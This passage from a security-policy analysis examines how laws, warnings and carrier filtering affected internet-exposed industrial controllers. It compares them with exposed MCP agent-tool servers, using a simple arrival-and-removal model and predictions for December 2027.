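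Censys then examined more than 50 federal organisations and sub-organisations. It found over 13,000 hosts, looked closely at about 1,300 and identified hundreds of exposed management interfaces, according to *Experts found hundreds of devices within federal networks having internet-exposed management interfaces* (Paganini, 2023). These included Lantronix console servers, which Censys noted should never be directly reachable from the internet under the directive. Paganini's description of the devices as clearly non-compliant was premature, because the article appeared exactly 14 days after the directive and the 14-day deadline for each device runs from its discovery.

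The survey would make a good baseline for measuring the directive's effect, but nobody appears to have published a second count by the same method. CISA could do so, since it told The Record that it was using commercial tools to find exposed equipment, and its guidance included plans to scan for interfaces and notify agencies. Unlike the researchers who wrote to controller owners in 2016, CISA knows which agency to contact and can order it to respond.

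The directive does not cover utilities, hospitals or private companies. Commercial cloud providers did not have to act on it either, according to FedRAMP (2023), the programme that approves cloud services for government use.

Other directives require agencies to fix flaws that CISA lists in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The best evidence that listing a flaw matters beyond government comes from Cleo, a maker of file-transfer software. According to Pogorelec, a median of 1.9% of exposed Cleo hosts upgraded each month until CISA listed two critical flaws and a ransomware gang claimed attacks. By January 2025, 63% of the hosts still being seen had moved to a newer version. The listing and the attacks came too close together to separate their effects, and upgrading a host does not take it off the internet.

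Orders to patch are a poor fit for industrial equipment, because an update may mean stopping a plant and testing everything again. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, had eight analysts review all of the nearly 1,400 flaws in the catalogue. They estimated that 65% could affect software found in industrial environments. Only 13% came with specific instructions for reducing the risk without a patch. The team worked out its own alternatives to patching for 198 flaws, and the most common was to separate networks from each other. Plants may therefore find it easier to follow a rule that limits exposure than one that requires updates.

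Directive 26-02, issued in February 2026, covers routers, firewalls and similar network-edge devices that no longer receive security updates from their makers. GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* (2026) reports that agencies had to list these devices by 5 May 2026 and must remove them in stages over 24 months. A similar rule for utilities would have made them look for old equipment, such as the discontinued MicroLogix 1100 controllers that attackers targeted in July. But the directive binds only federal agencies, and it is too recent for its results to have been measured.

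### The fall in Europe

The strongest case that a law reduced exposure comes from the European Union. Its NIS2 directive sets minimum security standards for organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, water and health. Member states had to write it into national law by 17 October 2024. Censys found that Europe's share of exposed industrial hosts fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026.

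The number of hosts in Europe fell 9%, from about 47,100 (36.5% of 129,000) to 42,900 (32% of 134,000). In the rest of the world it rose 11%, from 81,900 to 91,100. That growth accounts for more than half of the drop in Europe's share. If Europe had kept all 47,100 hosts, its share would still have fallen to about 34%.

The European fall does not depend on the correction that Censys made in August 2026. Before the correction, Censys counted 138,000 hosts worldwide, 31% of them in Europe (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). That is about 42,800 European hosts, almost the same as the corrected number. Asia's share was 27% before the correction and 25% after it, so most of the hosts that Censys removed were probably in Asia.

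The decline was also concentrated in France, Italy and Belgium, which accounted for about 85% of the fall in Europe's share, according to Censys. The combined share of all other European countries fell by only about 0.7 of a percentage point. Because the world total was growing, their combined number of hosts changed little, by no more than 900 in either direction.

NIS2 was in force in only two of those three countries. Italy's law took effect on 16 October 2024 and Belgium's on 18 October 2024, according to Legiscope's *NIS2 Enforcement Tracker 2026* (2026). France was one of the 23 states that received a formal notice in November 2024, as listed in the European Commission's *The Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2* (2024). The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* reports that the Commission took France, Ireland, Spain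 and the Netherlands to the EU's top court in July 2026, when they were more than 20 months late.

The French National Assembly passed the NIS 2 bill (Dalloz Actualité, *L’Assemblée adopte enfin le projet de loi cybersécurité*) on 17 November 2026, months after the period Censys measured. The bill would let the national security agency, Anssi, either announce an attack or make an organisation tell its customers about it (Loupia, 2026, *Projet de loi NIS 2*).

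French companies may have prepared early, but Anssi published its working list of recommended measures only in March 2026, and the list is not binding. France has also imposed 23 rules on designated essential operators under a 2018 act, including a rule to partition their networks (Philippe, Bouafy and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*). Those rules may well have reduced exposure, but they do not explain why the fall came after 2024.

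Other countries give a mixed picture. Umbelino's figures compare the first and second halves of 2025, protocol by protocol:

| Country | National NIS2 law | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | In force from October 2024 | Modbus −42%, KNX −50%, Fox −16%, BACnet +80% |
| Italy | In force from October 2024 | Among the three countries behind most of Europe's fall |
| Lithuania | Not among the 23 late states | IEC 104 (power grids) +107% |
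| France | Not in force in the period measured | Among the three countries behind most of Europe's fall |
| Portugal | None by August 2025 | Modbus +86%, BACnet +59%, KNX +37% |
| Netherlands | In force from August 2026 | Modbus +56% |
| Germany | In force from December 2025 | Software for backup power supplies +109% |

The date for Portugal comes from Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* (2025). Five of the seven rows fit the theory that NIS2 reduced exposure, with Lithuania and France as the exceptions. Umbelino singled out the most striking changes, which makes the fit look better than it is. The Belgian figures also compare two halves of 2025 that both came after the Belgian law took effect, so they do not show exposure before it.

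Belgium's figures rose for BACnet but fell for KNX and Fox. Umbelino attributes the BACnet rise to new building controls, but KNX and Fox are building protocols too. A general duty to manage risk would not obviously produce this pattern, though a change in practice at one large installer or network operator could.

NIS2 also covers only some of the owners. It generally leaves out small companies, and Legiscope puts the number of organisations it covers at about 160,000 across the EU. Most exposed industrial hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, where the owner may be a small utility, a farm or a shop. NIS2 requires the organisations it covers to take at least ten kinds of security measure, but a ban on internet-facing controllers is not one of them. Some Italian duties begin only after an individual notice or a set period, so some owners may not have had to do much by early 2026.

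Enforcement was probably too light to deter anyone. Under NIS2, national laws must allow maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most important organisations. Legiscope could not confirm any NIS2 fine against a company by 28 September 2026, though it did not rule one out. In January 2026 the European Commission had already proposed changes to simplify the directive in its *Proposition de directive du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2026).

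Mobile networks offer another explanation. *The State of the Internet in France* (2026), by the French telecommunications regulator Arcep, reports that 83% of mobile customers in France could use IPv6 at the end of 2025, up 13 points in a year. A carrier that moves customers to IPv6 often makes them share IPv4 addresses, and outsiders usually cannot open a connection to a device behind a shared address. An IPv4 scan would stop finding a controller moved behind one, even if its owner had done nothing. Arcep's figures cover mobile customers in general, and industrial modems may have moved more slowly.

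A 9% fall can also happen without a law. Forescout's counts for the United States and Canada fell by almost half in the years to 2024 without anything like NIS2. Italy's count rose over the same period, so it included many recent additions that could drop out again.

Censys writes that NIS2 "may be one factor" and that its data does not establish causation. The evidence supports little more than that. The law may have helped in Belgium and Italy, but it cannot have been the main cause in France, and the published figures do not show how much each country contributed to the fall.

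Censys could test the idea further with data it already has. Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania were the only member states that did not receive the Commission's notice in November 2024. If NIS2 reduced exposure, exposure in those four should have started to fall after October 2024 relative to the other 23, and more sharply on business networks, where the larger organisations are, than on mobile networks. A fall that began before October 2024, or that occurred on one carrier in one month, would suggest another cause.

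### What manufacturers may sell

Since 1 January 2020, California's SB-327 has required connected devices sold in the state to have "reasonable" security features. A device that accepts logins from outside its local network meets this standard if it has its own unique password or makes the user set up a new login before first use. The law covers any physical object that connects to the internet, so it can apply to a PLC. But the password clause doesn't cover a Modbus device with no login at all, which is subject only to the vaguer general requirement.

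The law also does not apply to equipment already installed. In November 2023, almost four years after the law took effect, attackers were still getting into Unitronics controllers with default credentials. If owners replace about 4% of their controllers a year, only about a quarter of the exposed controllers would have been sold since January 2020, and even fewer would have been sold in California.

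The United Kingdom's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, in force since 29 April 2024, bans universal default passwords and requires companies to provide a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. It was written for consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, so it largely does not apply to factory controllers (PLCs). Scanning home cameras before and after April 2024 would test the law more fairly than counting PLCs.

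The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader, covering most hardware and software sold in the EU. Products must have a secure default configuration, protect against unauthorised access and have as few points of entry as possible. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, and the act will apply in full in December 2027 (Magrez, 2026, *Le Gouvernement accélère sur la déclinaison des règles européennes de cybersécurité*). The act therefore cannot have contributed to the European decline, except through manufacturers who changed their products early.

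If 4% of exposed European controllers are replaced each year, only about one in five would be new enough to fall under the act's main rules by the end of 2032, even if every manufacturer complies. Software changes much faster, so the act may matter more for agent tools than for industrial controllers.

### What carriers could block

Network providers can block internet traffic to controllers they do not own. Many already block certain ports for all customers, such as those that worms use to spread between Windows computers, and EU rules on open internet access allow blocking when it protects the security of customers' equipment. A provider could also block incoming connections to the usual Modbus port.

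Pogorelec reports that Verizon's cellular network alone has 10% of the world's exposed hosts, or about 13,400. If all of them are in the United States, they make up nearly a third of the country's total. Even under generous assumptions, warnings that did not get past the carriers would remove perhaps 3% of the world's exposed hosts, so a filter on Verizon's network could remove about three times as many.

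However, a filter would cut off utilities that read their own pumps over the open internet, and they would need notice and another way to connect. It would also miss many exposed operator screens, 27.5% of which are on Verizon's network, because they often run on ordinary web ports that no carrier could block. Most industrial hosts also run an ordinary service such as a website, so many would stay reachable after the industrial port was blocked. A scan for Modbus would then show a large improvement even though part of the risk remained.

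Carriers could avoid some of this by giving new industrial connections a private address unless the customer asks for a public one. This would work like a secure default in software. Its effect would be easy to measure because the change would start on a known date on a known network. Umbelino asks less of providers, suggesting that they watch for industrial protocols on their networks, warn affected customers and treat exposed controllers as a serious category of abuse.

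Japan has gone furthest in using internet providers to deliver warnings. Under its NOTICE programme, which began in February 2019, a government research institute tries common passwords on devices across the country's networks, and participating providers warn customers whose devices accept one. Japan had to change its law first, because logging in to a stranger's device is normally a crime. The amended law permits these login attempts but does not require customers to secure their devices.

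NOTICE's first results, from June 2019, covered about 90 million addresses and led to only 147 warnings. Most devices that required a password did not accept the common ones. The test works by guessing passwords, so it does not suit devices that require none, such as plain Modbus controllers. NOTICE also has no unwarned group for comparison, and changing the password list could by itself change the number of warnings.

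Port filtering does little to reduce the exposure of agent tools, because most MCP servers use the same ports as ordinary websites. The nearest equivalent would be for a cloud company to test its customers' web addresses for MCP and ask them to confirm before it lets an unprotected server accept requests from the public.

### Who answers for an MCP server

None of these laws mentions agent tools. How far they apply depends on whether a server is a product or a service, and on who runs it. SB-327 and the British act regulate physical devices, so neither covers downloaded software. CISA's directive 23-02 covers dedicated interfaces for administering devices and networks but excludes programming interfaces for managing cloud services. Its 14-day deadline would not apply to most open MCP servers at federal agencies, though an agency running one would probably break other security rules.

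The two European laws reach further, and in different ways. The Cyber Resilience Act follows products on the market, while NIS2 follows organisations. On a plain reading, they would divide up MCP servers like this:

| Kind of MCP server | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| A package that a company supplies as part of its business | Yes, from December 2027 | Only through the organisations that use it |
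| Free code that a hobbyist publishes without commercial purpose | No | No |
| A hosted server that a company's own app needs in order to work | Yes, as part of the app | If the company is in a covered sector |
| A stand-alone hosted server | Generally no | If the provider is covered, for example as a cloud company |
| An internal tool that a company builds for its own staff | No, since it is never on the market | If the company is in a covered sector |

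The customer database that Zhou and colleagues found open belongs in the last row. Its owner never sold it, so the Cyber Resilience Act would not apply, and NIS2 would apply only to an owner of the right size and sector. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would be more useful because it requires almost any organisation that handles personal data, whatever its size, to secure that data properly. Because the harm from agent tools is mostly to data, privacy regulators may deal with them more than the authorities that supervise power stations do.

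It can also be hard to say who made a server. A developer may take an official software kit, add a package from a registry and have an AI model write the rest. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer is whoever markets the finished product under their own name, and they must check its components. Organisations that maintain free software for commercial use count as "stewards", which must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities but do not face fines.

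The maintainers of MCP's official kits would probably be stewards, so the people with the most influence over whether new servers require a login by default would have some of the lightest duties. A company that ships a product built with a kit would be responsible for any insecure default it left in place, which gives it a reason to press the maintainers for a better one.

Some official guidance already covers agent tools. In February 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, published a concept paper on how AI agents should identify themselves and get permission to act, which lists MCP among the relevant standards. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit which tools an agent can use. Both are voluntary and written mainly for organisations that deploy agents, whereas an open server is dangerous because of callers its owner never agreed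 to serve.

New legislation would struggle to keep up with the spread of exposed agent tools. The EU adopted NIS2 in December 2022, and French deputies voted on the law to apply it almost four years later. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, first shipped with a control panel on 5 January 2026. Pogorelec reports that Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April. Regulators who want to act within the next year will have to use the owners' existing legal duties, such as those under data protection law and, where it is in force, NIS2.

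## Projecting the industrial record onto agent tools

Warnings, attacks and laws have each led operators to close off some exposed controllers, yet the world total has stayed roughly level for years. Agent tools are too new for anyone to know whether they will follow the same course. A simple model of how exposed systems appear and disappear helps to compare the two, because the same count can result from many short-lived servers or fewer long-lasting ones.

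### Arrivals and removals

Let N be the number of exposed systems. Each day *a* new ones come online, and a fraction *r* of the existing ones disappear because owners close them, machines fail or hosting contracts lapse. The daily change is then:

dN/dt = a − rN

While N is small, arrivals outnumber removals and N grows. Removals grow with it until the two are equal, and N settles at a/r. If 100 systems arrive each day (a) and 1% of those online disappear each day (r), N settles at 10,000. The half-life, the time for half of any group of systems to disappear, is ln 2/r, or 69 days in this example. If N is pushed away from a/r, half the gap closes in the same time.

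Three measurements give very different removal rates:

| Source | Share lost | Half-life | Arrivals needed to hold the total steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla, MCP servers | 41.6% in three days | 3.9 days | About 3,450 a day, for 21,000 services |
| Aleinikov, listed MCP endpoints | 6% in about 11 weeks | 2.3 years | About 17 a day, for 21,000 services |
| Dodson and colleagues, controllers | Under 40% in about four years | Over 5.4 years | Under 47 a day, for 134,000 hosts |

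Censys had found 21,000 MCP services by 6 May 2026. If 41.6% of them vanished every three days, 16.4% would vanish every day, and each daily count would have to include about 3,450 new servers to replace them. That is more than 1.2 million new servers a year, which is hard to believe. Padilla's scans found far fewer new servers, and many of the missing ones were probably just slow to answer.

Aleinikov reports that 6% of the hosted servers added to the AllMCPs directory in September 2026 were offline by 30 November. That figure may overstate removals, because hosted community servers in the directory have an uptime of 94%, so about 6% would be offline at any moment through ordinary outages. But a directory also misses the servers that disappear fastest, because people seldom list a server they set up for an afternoon's test.

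### Why campaigns fade and defaults last

A notification campaign raises *r* for a few days, then *r* falls back to its old value. Since *a* has not changed, the total gradually returns to its previous level.

Suppose a campaign persuades owners to close 2,000 of the 21,000 MCP services in one day. If the half-life is 3.9 days, the number exposed is only about 160 below its old level two weeks later, because most of the closed services would have gone anyway. If the half-life is 2.3 years, the number is still nearly 1,500 lower after a year. Anyone with limited time to send notices should therefore check again after a few weeks and write to the owners of the services still online.

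Controllers last long enough for a campaign's benefit to persist, but the benefit is small. Under the generous assumptions used earlier, warnings would close about 4,400 controllers, and the total would still be about 3,900 lower a year later. That reduction is about the size of Censys's August 2026 correction, so nobody could confidently detect it in the published totals.

A secure default reduces *a*, which lowers the level at which the total settles. If it halved the number of newly exposed servers, the total would eventually fall from 21,000 to 10,500. With a half-life of 3.9 days, the total would be close to that within two weeks, but with a half-life of 2.3 years, it would take 2.3 years to fall halfway.

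Permanently raising *r* would work faster. If a cloud company doubled the removal rate by testing its customers' servers every week and suspending the dangerous ones, the total would also settle at half its old level, but in half the time. A research team that sends one round of emails cannot achieve this, because the gain comes from repeating the test.

### Few arrivals, most of the exposure

The model assumes that every server is equally likely to disappear, which is clearly wrong for agent tools. Suppose 1,000 servers come online each day, 980 with a half-life of 3.9 days and 20 with a half-life of 2.3 years. After a year, about 5,500 of the short-lived servers and 6,300 of the long-lived ones would be online. The long-lived servers would be only 2% of arrivals but more than half of the servers that a scan found, and their share would keep rising.

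Nobody has followed MCP servers for long enough to confirm this pattern, but SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* found a very similar one in Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. SentinelLABS, working with Censys, recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 exposed hosts over 293 days. The 36% of hosts seen only once accounted for less than 1% of the observations, while the 13% seen more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76%. Those roughly 23,000 hosts therefore made up about three quarters of what an average scan found.

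The short-lived part is probably smaller than it looks. A home connection can get a new address each week, so a single computer may appear as many hosts that each lasted a few days. Address changes cannot create the lasting core, because a computer is counted there only if it keeps its address.

MCP servers probably split the same way. Most that come online are likely to be short-lived, and they make it hard to see a lasting minority that resembles industrial equipment. An owner sets up one of these lasting servers for a purpose, keeps it running because it works, and has little reason to look at it again. Padilla's most dangerous servers disappeared about half as often as the rest, which suggests that some people rely on them. Closing a lasting server reduces the total for years, while warnings about short-lived ones achieve almost nothing.

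### Six features compared

How closely the lasting servers follow the industrial course depends on several differences between the two technologies.

| Feature | Controllers | Agent tools | The industrial course is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 20 to 30 years in service | Days for most, perhaps years for some | Less likely, except for the lasting minority |
| Cost of repair | Often new hardware or a stopped plant | A changed setting or a day's work | Less likely |
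| Remote updating | Difficult, and rarely done | Easy, but often neglected | A little less likely |
| Owner of the address | Mostly consumer and mobile networks | Mostly cloud companies | Less likely |
| Growth | Roughly flat | Fast | More likely |
| Harm if misused | Physical and hard to miss | Stolen data or hijacked machines | Less likely for hijacked machines, more likely for stolen data |

**Lifetime and repair.** Securing an MCP server takes little effort, but that helps only if someone still maintains the server, which may not be the case after its developer leaves the company.

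**Remote updating.** Oliveira and Fiser's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers*, a follow-up to TrendAI's count of 492 exposed servers, found 1,467. Of these, 1,227 (84%) used an older network transport that the protocol has since replaced. Only about 2% of the servers in Kraishan's scan of listed code declared that transport. Exposed servers may be much older than published ones. The older transport may also be easier for a scanner to recognise, since a plain request to a standard path is often enough. If age explains even half of the difference between the two shares, many developers are as slow to update software as factories are to update controllers, although updating costs developers far less.

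Cloud hosting makes owners easier to reach, but agent tools won't necessarily stay in the cloud. When SentinelLABS classified networks by type, 56% of the exposed Ollama hosts were on fixed-line telecommunications networks, which include home connections. SentinelLABS warns that attackers may be able to reach such machines when security teams have no contractual or legal authority to act. MCP servers that people run at home, or behind the consumer tunnels that OX Security found, would have the same problem. As people run more agents on their own computers, the networks hosting exposed tools will look more like those hosting exposed industrial controllers.

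Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported on 28 July 2026 that the MCP software kits were being downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January. Neither figure measures exposure, because automated builds download the same kit repeatedly and a few large companies' servers could handle most of the calls. Oliveira and Fiser's count, which tripled, is a more direct measure, although better searching may explain some of the increase.

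Fast growth also makes it harder to tell how long servers last. If the number of servers quadrupled every year and none ever closed, half of them would still be less than six months old, so finding many young servers is not evidence that servers close quickly. Controllers had to be online for years before Dodson and colleagues could show how long they stay, and agent tools will also have to be online for years before anyone can show this for them.

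**Harm if misused.** Criminals are already attacking agent tools, and the decoy controllers of 2015 received nothing comparable. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoys run by Wiz recorded credential theft, cryptocurrency mining and command execution. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes scanners that send MCP's opening request across the internet and look for AI assistants' configuration files and credentials.

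Frequent attacks should lead some owners of agent tools to act sooner than controller owners did. A company whose rented machine starts mining cryptocurrency gets a large bill, and the hosting company may suspend the machine. That raises *r* without anyone sending a warning. Data theft brings no such bill, so a server that leaks data could stay online as long as a pumping station's controller.

### Controllers or databases?

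Exposed databases and cloud services are the obvious alternative precedent to industrial controllers. Padilla makes this comparison and argues that missing logins in MCP are a structural fault rather than carelessness. Elasticsearch and Redis, two widely used data stores, once accepted connections from anyone by default, and their users faced a large-scale cleanup. Padilla concludes that optional security fails when a developer can put a server on the internet with one command, and recommends that MCP's software development kits require a login unless the developer turns it off.

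Padilla writes that MCP gained its network transport after the local one, but the first version already had both. This strengthens the case for a default, since the designers must have expected people to run MCP servers over a network.

Ollama is a harder objection. By default, it accepts connections only from its own machine, as newer versions of MongoDB do, and an owner has to change a setting to expose it. Researchers still found 175,108 exposed hosts. A secure default means fewer new exposed hosts than there would otherwise be, but many people will override it if the product is popular enough and they want to reach it from elsewhere. A stricter default like that of Redis should stop more of them.

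Operators of databases and cloud services did not solve their exposure problem quickly either. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* reported more than 3.6 million reachable MySQL database servers in May 2022. In the same year, Shadowserver found over 450,000 interfaces for controlling Kubernetes clusters, of which more than 380,000 allowed some form of access. Both figures overstate the danger, because a reachable MySQL server normally still requires a password and "some form of access" can be slight. But they show that a modern product, run by technical people on rented machines, can be exposed in far larger numbers than industrial controllers are worldwide.

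Padilla also argues that MCP is worse than the cameras and routers that the Mirai malware took over, because every exposed server lets strangers run code on its host. The tool names that Censys collected suggest that most servers don't. The cameras were also in homes, and their owners had never heard of the flaw, so they resemble industrial controllers more closely than they resemble most MCP servers.

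Umbelino writes that industrial systems carry "baggage no other domain has to manage", which is a reason to doubt any comparison with agent tools. Industrial devices outlive the engineers who installed them, and plants cannot tolerate downtime. Very little of this applies to a web service written in 2026.

Databases are the better precedent for most agent tools. Both are run by people who write software for a living, mostly on cloud machines, and criminals can profit from both. In both cases, a new default can reach most new copies within months. The industrial record fits better in two respects. First, MCP is a standard that many kits and developers implement, as many manufacturers implement Modbus, whereas MongoDB's maker could change the default in every new copy of its own product. MCP's maintainers can make a login the default in the official kits, but that change won't reach developers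 who use other kits. Second, a minority of servers is likely to stay exposed for a long time, and their owners may have forgotten that they exist.

Experience with industrial controllers suggests that the number of exposed servers will stay high and that new security features will go almost unused for a decade, whereas experience with databases suggests that logins will spread among new servers as soon as development kits require them. Old servers would remain open until someone upgrades or retires them.

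### Four predictions for 1 December 2027

The following predictions could all be wrong. The date falls a few days before the main duties of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply, so the law should have little influence on the results, except through manufacturers who prepare early.

| Measure | Starting point | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| MCP services that answer a stranger, counted by Censys | 21,000 (6 May 2026) | More than 40,000 |
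| Hosted endpoints in AllMCPs that list their tools without a login | 53% (30 November 2026) | More than 40% |
| Services offering system control and services offering database queries, sorted by Censys's patterns | 687 and 1,056 (28 April 2026) | More than 1,500 and more than 2,300 |
| Services found by 6 May 2026 that still answer | 21,000 to be followed up | Between 15% and 50% |

The counts have to use a fixed method. A scanner that sends only the opening handshake that Model Context Protocol (2026) removed in July could make the first and third predictions appear wrong because it misses servers that answer only the new requests. The scanner should send both the old and new requests, count each server once even if it answers both, and exclude known decoys.

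Exposure of AI tools in general grew 63% in nine months. At that pace, the total of 21,000 exposed services would reach about 59,000 by December 2027. Some of the 63% growth probably came from better detection, so 40,000 is a more cautious threshold. If the total stayed near 21,000, it would resemble the industrial plateau. If it fell well below 21,000, that would mean owners and hosting companies were removing servers faster than developers were exposing new ones, which has never happened for long worldwide with industrial controllers.

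**The share without a login.** This prediction assumes the protocol will keep logins optional, and it would probably fail if the popular kits started requiring them in 2027. If the number of hosted endpoints in the directory doubled and every new one required a login, the open share would fall from 53% to about 26%, even if no existing owner changed anything. Such a drop would be strong evidence for the database precedent and for the effect of defaults. The directory's mix may also change, so the study by Zhou and colleagues is worth repeating at the same time.

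The April counts came from 12,520 services. If the mix stayed the same as the total grew to 21,000, about 1,150 services offered system control in May and 1,770 offered database queries. The thresholds are about 30% higher than these estimates. That is a smaller rise than the one predicted for the total, because attackers and hosting companies are likely to deal with servers offering these dangerous tools first. If both counts fell while the total doubled, pressure from attacks would be reducing the exposure of agent tools much more effectively than it did for controllers.

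**Survival.** The two measured removal rates for MCP servers differ most in their predictions here. Padilla's rate would leave none of the 21,000 services after 19 months, while the rate for AllMCPs' September listings would leave 63%. A mixed population should fall somewhere between. If fewer than 15% survive, there is hardly a lasting minority to worry about, and the industrial comparison is of little use. If more than half survive, agent tools already last much as controllers do, despite their other differences.

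Censys could run this test without outside data. In April 2026 it stored a fingerprint of each service's tool names. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so a researcher needs that fingerprint or the server's name to confirm that the same server is still there. Developers add and rename tools, so a partial match should count. A service should count as gone only after repeated attempts to reach it over a week have failed.
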